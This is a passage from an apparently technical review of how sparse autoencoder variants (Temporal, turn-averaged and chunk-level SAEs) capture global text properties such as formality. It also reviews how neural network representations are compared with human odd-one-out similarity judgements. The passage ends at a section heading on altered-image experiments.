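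The nested loss could still help the autoencoder learn a formality feature, because a small dictionary gains most from features that are useful on many tokens. If a property of size $s$ occurs on a share $p$ of tokens and the decoder's offset supplies its average, a dedicated feature reduces the mean squared error by $p(1-p)s^2$. This is 0.0225 for formality, with $s = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$, and 0.0099 for a word of size 1 that makes up 1% of tokens. Only such words that make up more than about 2.3% of tokens would reduce the error more than formality and take priority in the small dictionary. But the formality feature would still have to compete for a place among the active features at each token.

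The nesting doesn't seem to be enough in practice. Bhalla and colleagues searched a public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B and found dozens of features for the word "the". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the early features, although general, may not recur when researchers repeat the training or change the sparsity. A formality feature that appeared in only one training run would be weak evidence that the SAE had found a natural unit of the model.

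### Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues' own design, the Temporal SAE, keeps a nested loss with two sizes and adds a reward for features that stay similar from one token to the next. The first 20% of the features, designated high-level, must reconstruct the representation by themselves, and all the features together must also reconstruct it. The other 80% therefore learn mostly what the high-level features leave out.

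The new term applies only to the high-level features. Take $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts, and let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations at token $t$ of text $i$. With $s$ for cosine similarity, the term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

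plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The loss is low when a token's code resembles that of its neighbour and differs from those of tokens in other texts. Without the comparison with other texts, the SAE could satisfy the term by giving every token the same code.

A formality feature would lower this loss, because neighbouring tokens nearly always share a register. But we should expect this training to favour topic over formality, because a specific topic distinguishes a text from nearly all others, while register distinguishes it from only about half.

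Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with about 16,000 features, 20 of them active per token on average, on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B. They tested them mainly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Using the last 20 tokens of each question, they trained probes on the SAE features to predict three labels:

- the subject of the question, such as professional medicine, which stands for topic
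- which question the token came from, which stands for context
- the token's part of speech, which stands for syntax

Temporal SAEs did clearly better than Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on topic and context, with little or no loss on part of speech. The temporal and Matryoshka SAEs each explained 75% of the variance in Gemma's representations, and the ordinary SAE explained 76%. All three compute their features from one token at a time, so this is good evidence that the other two missed information about topic that the model stores at individual tokens.

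The result for context is less impressive than it looks, because the contrastive term trains the features to do almost exactly this task, recognising which tokens come from the same text. Subject labels are a fairer test, because the training never groups different questions on the same subject.

Changing the design shifts the balance between context and syntax. The table shows how each change affected probes on five features of the Pythia SAE:

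| Change to the Temporal SAE | Topic | Context | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make 50% of features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make 10% of features high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Reward similarity without comparing other texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Comparing tokens that are further apart captures longer-lasting properties better and grammar worse. No setting is best for every kind of concept, so a researcher has to decide which kind to look for before training the SAE. This removes part of the original appeal of SAEs, which was that nobody had to specify the concepts beforehand.

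In steering tests across 30 features, the high-level features also offered a better trade-off between introducing the concept and keeping the text coherent. Strong steering with Matryoshka features often made the model repeat tokens. The features tested were mostly for topics, such as court cases and vaccines, and none was for formality.

### A "legal and formal language" feature in preference data

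One Temporal SAE feature did receive a label that mentions formality, "legal and formal language". Bhalla and colleagues found it while studying an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two replies from an AI assistant. They averaged each feature's activation over each reply and compared chosen with rejected replies in the first 1,000 pairs. This feature was among the 15 most elevated in the rejected replies.

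Bhalla and colleagues attribute the pattern to length. A general preference for informal replies can't explain it, because "informal personal anecdotes" was in the same top 15. Often both replies were bad, with one complying at length with a harmful request and the other giving a short, irrelevant sentence. People tended to choose the short one. Rejected replies averaged 49.2 tokens and chosen ones 37.8. The difference in this feature's activation between the two replies also correlated with their difference in length, more strongly than it did for features about, say, violence.

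Bhalla and colleagues averaged the activation over each reply, so length can't have raised it simply by adding tokens. More likely, the longer replies contained more of the kind of text on which the feature fires. In one of the pairs with the largest difference, the rejected reply consisted mostly of long quotations from an article about immigration, so the feature may respond to quotation or to edited prose. A language model wrote the feature's label, and the researchers didn't check it against human ratings of formality. The feature is a promising candidate for formality, but it hasn't passed tests such as firing on formal texts without legal vocabulary.

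### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace the problem to an assumption implicit in the SAE's loss. Minimising that loss is equivalent to finding the most probable code under a prior belief about codes. Because the sparsity penalty is a sum over tokens, this prior treats each token's code as independent of the others. It also assumes that every token needs about the same number of features.

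Neither assumption fits the representations measured in two language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe a token's representation rose with its position in the text. The representations of the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Any 500 vectors would explain some variance, since they span up to 500 dimensions, but the overlap is still large.

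They therefore divide each representation into a part predictable from the context and a new part:

$$x_t \approx D\,(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}).$$

The matrix $D$ holds the feature directions. An attention layer computes the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted average of information from earlier tokens, with weights that depend on the current token. An ordinary SAE then computes the new code $z_{n,t}$ from whatever remains. Training minimises the reconstruction error and limits the number of active features only in the new code, so formality does not count towards that limit at tokens where the context already predicts it.

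Reconstruction was about as good as with ordinary SAEs. To see what each code captured, Lubana and colleagues split the sequence of representations in Gemma-2-2B into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part. They scored, from 0 to 1, how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same tokens.

| | Slow part | Fast part |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
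| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

Some of this follows from the design, because a weighted average over earlier tokens usually changes slowly. The tests on particular texts are more informative. In 50 stories written by GPT-5, two tokens had much more similar predictable codes if they came from the same event, while ordinary SAE codes showed little of this pattern. In chats, a map of the predictable codes separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, although the method had not been trained on chats.

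Lubana and colleagues also report a small causal result. They gave Gemma a long random walk over a network of nine words, and it learned which words could follow which. They then used the predictable code to edit the last token's representation to match a different word's position in the network. Gemma's next prediction changed as expected for four of the nine words, and no other code produced this effect.

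Formality should mostly fall into the predictable part, since earlier tokens usually reveal a text's register. But that part is dense, so finding formality there would show that the network encodes it but wouldn't isolate it in a feature. The new code has readable features, and Lubana and colleagues give the example of a slang feature that fires on cue phrases. This suggests that the method may separate surface cues for register from the register itself, though they didn't test this.

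The method works better in some layers than in others. In some training runs on Llama, the new code dominated and the predictable code became useless. A different sparsity rule fixed this in the middle layers, but the predictable code still didn't dominate at a layer about 80% of the way through the model. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that isn't needed to predict the next word. If so, ordinary SAEs may suit those layers better.

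### Why averaging brings out global properties

A more direct approach is to average the representations over a text before training the SAE. In the earlier example of a top-2 SAE that dropped formality, each token's representation consisted of 1.0 of word identity, 0.6 of syntax and 0.3 of formality. If a formal text has 100 different words, ten in each of ten grammatical roles, averaging reduces each word's contribution along its own direction to 0.01 and each role's to 0.06, but leaves formality's at 0.3. A top-2 SAE trained on such averages would keep formality before any word or role.

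The same argument applies to noise. Suppose formality adds a constant 0.3 along some direction, and everything else about a token adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0. The signal-to-noise ratio for one token is then 0.3. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging 100 tokens divides its standard deviation by $\sqrt{100} = 10$, so the ratio rises to 3.

In real text the noise is correlated, because neighbouring tokens share a subject, an author and often a sentence. If every pair of tokens has a noise correlation of $\rho$, the ratio after averaging $n$ tokens is

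$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}}.$$

| Tokens averaged | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.01$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.13 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 9.49 | 2.86 | 0.94 |

With a correlation of 0.1, the ratio cannot exceed 0.95, however long the text. If the correlation fades with distance, as it does for words in the same sentence, a longer text still raises the ratio. The remaining noise comes from properties that last as long as formality does, such as topic. Averaging therefore removes the noise from individual words but not from other global properties. If topic contributes a constant 0.5 to the representation, it will still rank above formality in the average.

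### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, applied this idea to conversations. They averaged the representations over each turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and trained an otherwise ordinary SAE to reconstruct the average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

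The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and the SAE had 32,768 features, of which about 128 were active per turn. On held-out turns, its error was 9.7% of the average's squared length, compared with 35.5% for a token-level SAE reconstructing the same averages. Its error on individual tokens was 180%, which is worse than always outputting zero.

In one example, a reply gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The token-level SAE's active features concerned digits and arithmetic, and none concerned the error. But the turn-averaged feature may not track the error either, because a feature for all such puzzles would get the same label if the model nearly always got them wrong. Checking whether the feature also fires when the answer is 88 would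 help distinguish the two explanations.

Der and colleagues also ran larger comparisons on 2,000 turns. For each turn, Claude wrote a summary with 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent. A Claude judge then compared two lists of feature labels and chose the one that described the summary more completely. In a separate test, the judge received one list and had to pick the matching text out of ten. For token-level features, the researchers combined the activations across the turn by taking the maximum or the sum.

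| Features | Wins on describing the turn | Right text identified |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 73.9% |
| Token-level, maximum | 67.0% | 95.0% |
| Token-level, sum | 60.2% | 87.0% |
| Nested, sum | 31.5% | 70.6% |

The first column averages over all opponents, including a weak fifth method. Turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time against token-level features combined by taking the maximum. The averaging argument predicts this trade-off, since a rare word is the easiest way to recognise a text and averaging nearly erases it.

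The judge's verdicts depended heavily on how it was prompted. Across four setups, the average win rate of turn-averaged features ranged from 49.1%, roughly chance, to 83.1%. Both extremes came from the same model, and the setups differed only in whether the start of the model's answer was written for it. Der and colleagues consider the setup with the chance result unreliable because the other three all favoured turn-averaged features.

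The labels may also have favoured turn-averaged features. Claude labelled turn-averaged features by reading whole turns, but it labelled token-level features by reading texts with the strongest tokens marked, which encourages it to describe those tokens. The nested SAE's results in the table suggest that the labelling method affected the results. This SAE learned to reconstruct turn averages with half of its features and individual tokens with all of them, and about 99% of its top features for a turn came from the half trained on averages. Yet Claude labelled them by the token method, and they lost to both kinds of token-level features. When Der and colleagues replaced the judge with a numerical measure of similarity between labels and summaries, the nested features came second, just behind the turn-averaged ones (0.658 against 0.663).

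Formality had little influence on any of these scores. It shares one of the 24 fields, "linguistic sophistication", with vocabulary and sentence structure, so a list of labels could win easily without mentioning formality.

In another experiment, which comes closer to testing for register, Der and colleagues took replies that the model had written under opposite instructions, such as to be theatrical or subdued, and looked for features that were more active in one set. For "theatrical", the turn-averaged SAE had features for mock-medieval style and for crude, colloquial replies. But the token-level SAE, with activations summed over the reply, also had a feature for archaic and flowery language that distinguished the two sets slightly better than the best turn-averaged feature, so token-level SAEs evidently don't miss every kind of style. The search excluded features that were active on more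 than 20% of turns, so it would probably have excluded a general formality feature.

### Chunk-level SAEs

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, also average representations, but over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. They take two neighbouring chunks, A and B, from a document and run the model on each separately, so that neither chunk's representations contain information from the other. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ for the two averages and $\hat{y}$ for the SAE's output, they compare two main losses:

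$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\Big).$$

A Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs its own chunk, and a Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the neighbouring one. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both.

Cross-Chunk training loosely resembles the theory of natural latents, whose redundancy condition requires each part of a system to determine the same hidden variable. A word that occurs only in chunk A doesn't help predict the neighbouring chunk B, so training doesn't reward the SAE for encoding it. Formality and topic do help, because neighbouring chunks usually share them.

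Wang and colleagues trained every SAE on the same billion tokens, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with about 128 active at once. They sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if one meaning or function explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, explained the pattern. Of the sampled features, 17.2% were high-level for an ordinary SAE, 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 16.8% for a Temporal SAE, so by this measure rewarding similarity between neighbouring tokens didn't help.

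Since the model and the training text were the same, this is fairly strong evidence that the choice of SAE affects how many high-level features we find. But most of Mean-Chunk's features still failed the test, and the category is broad enough that a feature for articles about volcanoes would pass. The census doesn't separately count features that concern style.

The advantage didn't extend to every task. On 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields, 66.6% of a paper's nearest neighbours in Mean-Chunk's code came from the same field, compared with 66.7% for the ordinary SAE and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk. Cross-Chunk was also best at matching two chunks from the same document when they shared few words. It ranked the right chunk in the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. This test resembles the context test for Temporal SAEs, since Cross-Chunk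 is trained to predict another chunk from the same document.

The experiment most relevant to formality tested whether features depend on surface cues. Wang and colleagues chose one feature in each SAE for backtracking, in which a writer abandons a plan after meeting an obstacle. They had a language model write passages that describe backtracking without words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of these passages, while the features from the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. The candidate reasoning features failed this kind of test when Ma and colleagues examined token-level SAEs.

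The test was designed to be difficult for the token-level SAEs. The new passages had to avoid the words that most strongly activated the token-level features, and a matching set of passages without backtracking had to include them. Wang and colleagues argue that this reflects real searches, where the passages of most interest may lack the usual words. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate across five kinds of reasoning.

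The scoring method also affected the results. A token-level feature normally counted as detecting a passage if its activation exceeded a threshold on any one token. When Wang and colleagues instead averaged the activations over chunks and reset the threshold, the ordinary SAE's detection rate on the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but its rate of correctly rejecting passages that contained only the cue words rose by 24 points. Some of the difference between SAEs may therefore come from how researchers combine activations across tokens afterwards.

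Encoding a larger unit doesn't always favour global properties. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes a whole reasoning step at a time, but its decoder also receives the earlier steps, so the code only needs to contain what the new step adds. If the earlier steps are formal, the decoder can infer the register from them, and including it in the code would do little to improve reconstruction, as in a text VAE.

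### Can averaging create the concept?

An SAE trained on averages could learn a feature that detects formality very accurately even if the model never represents the formality of a text, because averaging can count cue words for it, as it can for a probe. Suppose a model only marks formal cue words with +1 along some direction and informal ones with −1. With the writing habits of the two-register example, a formal text of 100 tokens with 20 cue words has an expected average of 0.12 along this direction, and an informal one has −0.12. The average has a standard deviation of 0.036 within each register, so its sign identifies the register of more than 99% of texts.

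Predicting a neighbouring chunk doesn't solve this problem, because a chunk with many formal words usually has a neighbour with many formal words.

One control is to run the model on each token separately, with no context, and average the resulting representations. If an SAE trained on these averages has an equally good formality feature, word counts are enough to produce it. A stricter test is to run the model on the full text but average only over tokens that carry little information about register on their own, such as "the", "of" and commas. If their representations still differ between the two library notices, the model must have taken that information from other words.

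Temporal SAEs are easier to test this way because they need no averaging. The "legal and formal language" feature has a separate activation at each token, so we could check whether it fires on "the" in formal texts but not in casual ones. If it did, even in formal texts without legal vocabulary, that would be much better evidence that the model tracks register than a high score on an average.

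## Comparison with human similarity judgements

Probes and SAE features test one named concept at a time. Psychologists instead ask people which things are alike, which doesn't require naming any concepts. Researchers can then check whether a network places the same things close together. Nearly all of this work uses pictures or names of objects, so it mainly tests general categories such as "animal" and bears only indirectly on properties of whole texts. But unlike probes, it measures how much a category matters in a representation compared with everything else encoded there.

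### The odd-one-out task

The largest collection of such judgements uses THINGS, a set of 1,854 objects. Participants see photographs of three objects and pick the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks. The collection now has 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people.

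To predict a choice, researchers measure the similarity $S$ of each pair of objects in the network's representations, often as a dot product. The two most similar objects belong together, so the remaining one is the odd one out. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(a \text{ is odd}) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T) + \exp(S_{ac}/T) + \exp(S_{bc}/T)},$$

where a higher temperature $T$ makes the choices more random.

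Suppose a network represents each picture with two numbers, one for leaf-like texture and one for being an animal:

| | Leaf-like texture | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1 | 1 |
| Fern | 2 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |

The similarity of lizard and fern is $1 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 2$. For lizard and dog it is 1, and for fern and dog it is 0. With $T = 1$, the probability that the dog is the odd one out is $e^2/(e^2 + e^1 + e^0) \approx 0.67$, compared with 0.24 for the fern and 0.09 for the lizard. Most people would presumably pick the fern.

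This network encodes "animal" perfectly, since a probe could read it from the second number. It fails the test because texture affects the similarities more than "animal" does. If we double the second number for every picture, the similarity between the lizard and the dog rises to 4, and the fern becomes the odd one out with a probability of 0.87. A poor match with human judgements therefore doesn't show that a network lacks a category.

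The usual score is the share of triplets on which the network's most probable choice matches the human choice. Guessing gives 33%. People agree with one another on about two thirds of THINGS triplets, so about 67% is the best score a model can be expected to get.

### Coarse, fine and class-boundary judgements

Muttenthaler and colleagues wanted to know at which level of the hierarchy vision models depart from human judgement. They collected a new dataset, Levels, in which 473 people judged triplets of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Coarse triplets show three different kinds of thing, fine triplets show three images of the same kind, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one class and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and the researchers used the majority answer as the standard.

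| Triplets | Original models | After retraining | One person against the others' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Class boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The original models did worst on coarse triplets. One standard image classifier scored 36%, barely better than guessing, although classifiers of this type scored over 80% on class boundaries. That classifier represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, did best of the original models on coarse triplets. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multimodal language models that Google has since replaced, did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better.

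Human response times show a similar gap. People take longer on triplets they find hard, so a human-like model should be less certain about those triplets. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the original models' uncertainty and people's response times ranged from −0.01 to 0.18.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then retrained the models on human-like judgements. Human data was too scarce for this, so they first built a "teacher" that could produce more:

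1. They took SigLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and fitted a linear transformation of its representations to the THINGS judgements, including how uncertain people were about each triplet.
2. They sorted the ImageNet images into 500 clusters by their transformed representations, and drew ten million triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. They trained each "student" model to reproduce the teacher's three probabilities for every triplet, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

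Retraining helped most on coarse triplets, as the table shows. The students' scores there exceed the human figure because a model that predicts the majority answer well can agree with it more often than a single person does. The human answers in Levels were not used in training. The correlation with response times on coarse triplets also rose, to about 0.5.

As expected, the students' representations of images from the same basic category moved closer together, and those of images from different broad categories moved apart, so lizards ended up near other animals. The students also did better on other tasks. With a single labelled example per class, they classified images more accurately in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Their accuracy also rose on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

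The first step, fitting the linear transformation, gives the most direct evidence on whether the network or the reading method is at fault. It raised SigLIP's accuracy on THINGS from 44% to 62%. A linear transformation can't add information, so SigLIP already encoded much of what people use to judge similarity, but its distances gave that information too little weight, as in the lizard example.

Fitting large-scale structure can also do damage. Suppose the fit multiplies the "animal" number by ten. Small differences in how strongly each photograph registers as an animal may then outweigh the differences in coat and build that distinguish breeds, and a dalmatian's nearest neighbour may no longer be another dalmatian. In 2023 Muttenthaler and several colleagues found that a transformation fitted only to human judgements matched people slightly better than one that also preserved near neighbours,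 but it did worse on practical tasks. They called the combined version, which was their remedy, gLocal. In the later work they used a simpler safeguard, adding to the loss

$$\lambda \,\Big\lVert W - \tfrac{\mathrm{tr}(W)}{p} I \Big\rVert_F^2,$$

where $W$ is the transformation and $p$ is the length of the representation. The penalty is zero if $W$ stretches every direction equally, which leaves the neighbours unchanged, and it grows as $W$ favours some directions over others. With this penalty, they found hardly any trade-off between matching people and doing practical tasks.

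### Which training objectives produce general categories

An image classifier's loss depends only on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. If it gives a dalmatian a 10% chance of being something else, the loss is the same whether the alternative is a beagle or a teapot. Training therefore doesn't directly reward representing dalmatians as more similar to fish than to teapots, although similar-looking classes may end up close together anyway.

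Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks to distinguish as few as two classes. To get the labels, they found the directions along which an existing network's representations of the ImageNet images vary most. Splitting the images at the median along the first direction gives two classes, splitting them again along the second gives four, and so on up to 64. They then trained networks from scratch, some on these labels and others on the original 1,000 categories, keeping everything else the same.

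The study compared networks with people using a 66-dimensional description of the THINGS objects, which other researchers had fitted to the 4.7 million choices. It calculated the dissimilarity of every pair of objects in the network and in this description, then correlated the two rankings. Networks trained on eight classes matched the human ranking better than networks trained on 1,000, and better than every large pretrained model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Eight-class labels carry at most three bits per image, compared with about ten for the original categories. Training on coarse labels with about 1% of the images still gave a better match than training on the 1,000 categories with all the images.

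Although the coarse labels came from networks that had already learned a lot about images, labels made without such networks also helped. Training on eight handmade classes, one for each combination of natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, matched human similarity judgements better than training on the 1,000 categories. Classes from the WordNet hierarchy of English nouns also did better than the 1,000 categories once there were at least ten of them. Classes based on raw pixels did badly, so coarse labels help only if they group the images in a meaningful way.

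The benchmark favours coarse training because most pairs of THINGS objects come from different broad categories. Mehta and Bonner report that the eight-class network did better for 82% of individual objects and in all ten broad groups they examined. But they scored each object by its similarity to all the others, most of which lie outside its group, so these results don't show that the network's similarities among dog breeds match people's judgements. They accept that fine-grained recognition needs further learning.

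Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, argue that people's representations are shaped by the constant need to learn new distinctions from a few examples. To test this, they took 7,251 features from an SAE trained on CLIP and turned each into a task. One feature might fire on fabric items and another on small animals. In each training episode, a small transformer received 120 images in sequence and had to predict whether a hidden feature fired on each one, inferring the category from earlier images and their answers. One of four existing vision models supplied the image representations, which passed through a learned linear layer before reaching the transformer. The researchers compared that layer's output with the vision model's original representations.

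The new representations predicted human choices on THINGS better for all four vision models. On Levels, they did better in every comparison except the fine triplets with CLIP, where there was no clear difference. In most comparisons, they also did better than representations from a network that learned the same tasks with a separate output for each, and so never had to infer which task it faced. This suggests that exposure to general categories doesn't fully explain the improvement.

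Demircan and colleagues also conclude that the tasks have to be high-level, because tasks about textures and parts of objects, taken from an earlier layer of CLIP, helped less. However, that layer supplied only 499 training tasks, which may explain part of the difference. A comparison with CLIP's raw activations has the same weakness, since it used only 768 tasks.

All three groups used training signals that reward general categories, whether through human-like judgements, broad labels or a stream of new categories. Changing only the images seems less effective. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested models trained on Ecoset, an image collection meant to reflect what people see in daily life, and found that they matched human judgements very poorly.

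Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that language models have a similar weakness, because predicting the next word mostly requires distinguishing between close candidates. The analogous change for formality would be to train a language model on something that depends on the register of a whole text.

### Language models and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin is a typical bird, and an orange is a more typical fruit than a squash.

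The researchers sorted the models' vectors for the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored how well the clusters matched those categories, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Vectors from the models' input layer scored about 0.45 on average, and vectors from each model's best layer about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times its size. Word vectors that predate these models did nearly as well, so broad categories can emerge from fairly simple statistics about which words occur together.

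The match with typicality was much weaker, with correlations below 0.2 for most models. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do and lose distinctions within categories. But these correlations come from the input layer, where each token has the same vector whatever the context, so they are weak evidence about what the models compute in later layers. The distinction between category membership and typicality still matters for formality, which varies by degree. A model could separate formal from informal texts and still rank the formal ones quite differently from human raters.

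Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used models' answers instead of their internal vectors. They asked 77 open-weight models questions of the form "which is more similar to a lion, a banjo or a car?" about 128 THINGS objects, and collected 35,000 answers from each model. They used the answers to build a 30-dimensional map of the objects for each model, then compared each map with one based on human choices.

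Models with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, matched the human map significantly better than models without it. Greater width in some internal components also predicted a better match, while the total number of parameters had little influence. Instruction tuning may have improved the maps partly by making the models better at answering in the required form, whether or not it changed their concepts. The researchers repeated the analysis with 213 abstract emotion words, which are less closely tied to pictures of objects.

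*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) predicted the choices directly from the representations of a language model, LLaMA3-70B. Accuracy stayed below the level at which people agree with one another, but the people had judged photographs, and the model's representations diverged from human judgements on visual properties.

### Comparing the dimensions behind the choices

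A single score shows how closely a network matches people but not which properties account for the match. To find those properties, researchers give each object a short list of non-negative numbers, most of them close to zero, and adjust the numbers until they predict the choices. Each position in the list is a dimension, which people can name by looking at the objects that score highest on it. The list resembles an SAE's code, except that it comes from choices rather than activations.

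The 66 human dimensions listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "food-related", "metallic or artificial", "red" and "long or thin". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Du and colleagues (2025) applied the method to millions of choices made by ChatGPT-3.5 and by Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early multimodal model. They also obtained 66 dimensions for each model. Many were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related", and the resulting descriptions of the objects closely matched the description derived from human choices.

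Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million simulated choices by VGG-16, an older image classifier, and 68 from the human data. Two experts, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was mainly about meaning or appearance. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning. VGG-16 had many more visual or mixed dimensions, as did four other networks. This visual bias was smaller but still present in CLIP, which learns from captions.

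The network's "animal" dimension shows that a label can be misleading. The highest-scoring images were animals, and several standard interpretability methods seemed to confirm the labels of such dimensions. For instance, images generated to maximise a dimension usually fitted its label. But when Mahner and colleagues compared the animal dimension with its human counterpart, they found animals that scored very low on the network's version, while cages and mesh scored high.

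Mahner and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, the network and people made the same choice for different reasons. Agreement on the odd one out is therefore weaker evidence of a shared concept than it appears.

### When the fitted mapping is too flexible

Many comparisons first fit a linear transformation to human choices, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did for their teacher. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, the transformation has a million adjustable weights. In the lizard example, just one change reversed the network's choice, so fitting a million weights may make very different networks appear to match human choices equally well.

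Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested how serious this problem is. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices and used each one to simulate human answers, with as much randomness as people show. They then fitted all 20 models to each set of simulated answers and checked which model best predicted new simulated answers. If the method works, the model that produced the answers should predict them best.

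With a few thousand triplets, the comparison identified the model that had produced the answers less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. Its success rate was still below half with 100,000 triplets and below 80% with 4.2 million. It often picked one version of CLIP when another model had produced the answers. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. The researchers attribute many of the errors to models whose representations changed a great deal during fitting. Less flexible fits identified the right model more reliably but predicted real human choices less well.

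Real experiments are harder still, because none of the candidate networks works exactly like the human mind. The network that best predicts people's judgements after a flexible fit may simply be the easiest to adjust to match them.

Given this objection, SigLIP's 62% after fitting isn't evidence that SigLIP is more human-like than its competitors. It still supports the narrower conclusion that SigLIP encoded the relevant information, because a fitted readout is the right tool for testing that. Avitan and Golan tested their fitted models on images left out of the fitting, and several still came close to the human ceiling, so the fits weren't just memorising particular pictures.

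When they compared similarities, Mehta and Bonner fitted nothing to the human data except the choice of layer. Demircan and colleagues fitted only a temperature for each participant. Their results are safer from this objection, but without fitting, a network can encode a category well and still score badly because it gives that category too little weight.

### What a formality triplet would need

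None of these experiments used whole texts, and the odd-one-out task would need some changes to test formality. Suppose the three texts are the formal and casual notices about the library and a formal notice about parking. If the network represents each topic along its own direction with a strength of 0.5, and formality along another with a strength of 0.3, the two library notices have a similarity of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and the two formal notices have a similarity of only $0.3^2 = 0.09$, so the parking notice is the odd one out. Most people would probably choose it too, although they can easily tell which notice is casual. The network's choice would match theirs even if the network didn't encode formality at all.

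If all three notices concern the library and only one is casual, the two formal notices have a similarity of $0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34$ with each other and 0.25 with the casual one. The casual notice is now the odd one out, and a network that doesn't represent formality could do no better than chance at picking it. As with probes, researchers would also have to control for surface cues.

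## Experiments with altered images: texture, parts and overall shape

Overall shape is a global concept, while texture and small parts are local. A researcher can alter one and keep the other by giving a cat in an image the skin of an elephant but keeping its outline, or by cutting the image into squares and shuffling them. Formality is harder to separate from surface cues, because those cues are part of what makes a text formal. Altered images therefore give a cleaner test of whether a network learns a global concept when local ones would do.

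Most early experiments used convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters and combine the results over larger and larger areas. The networks had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes.

### Cat shape, elephant texture

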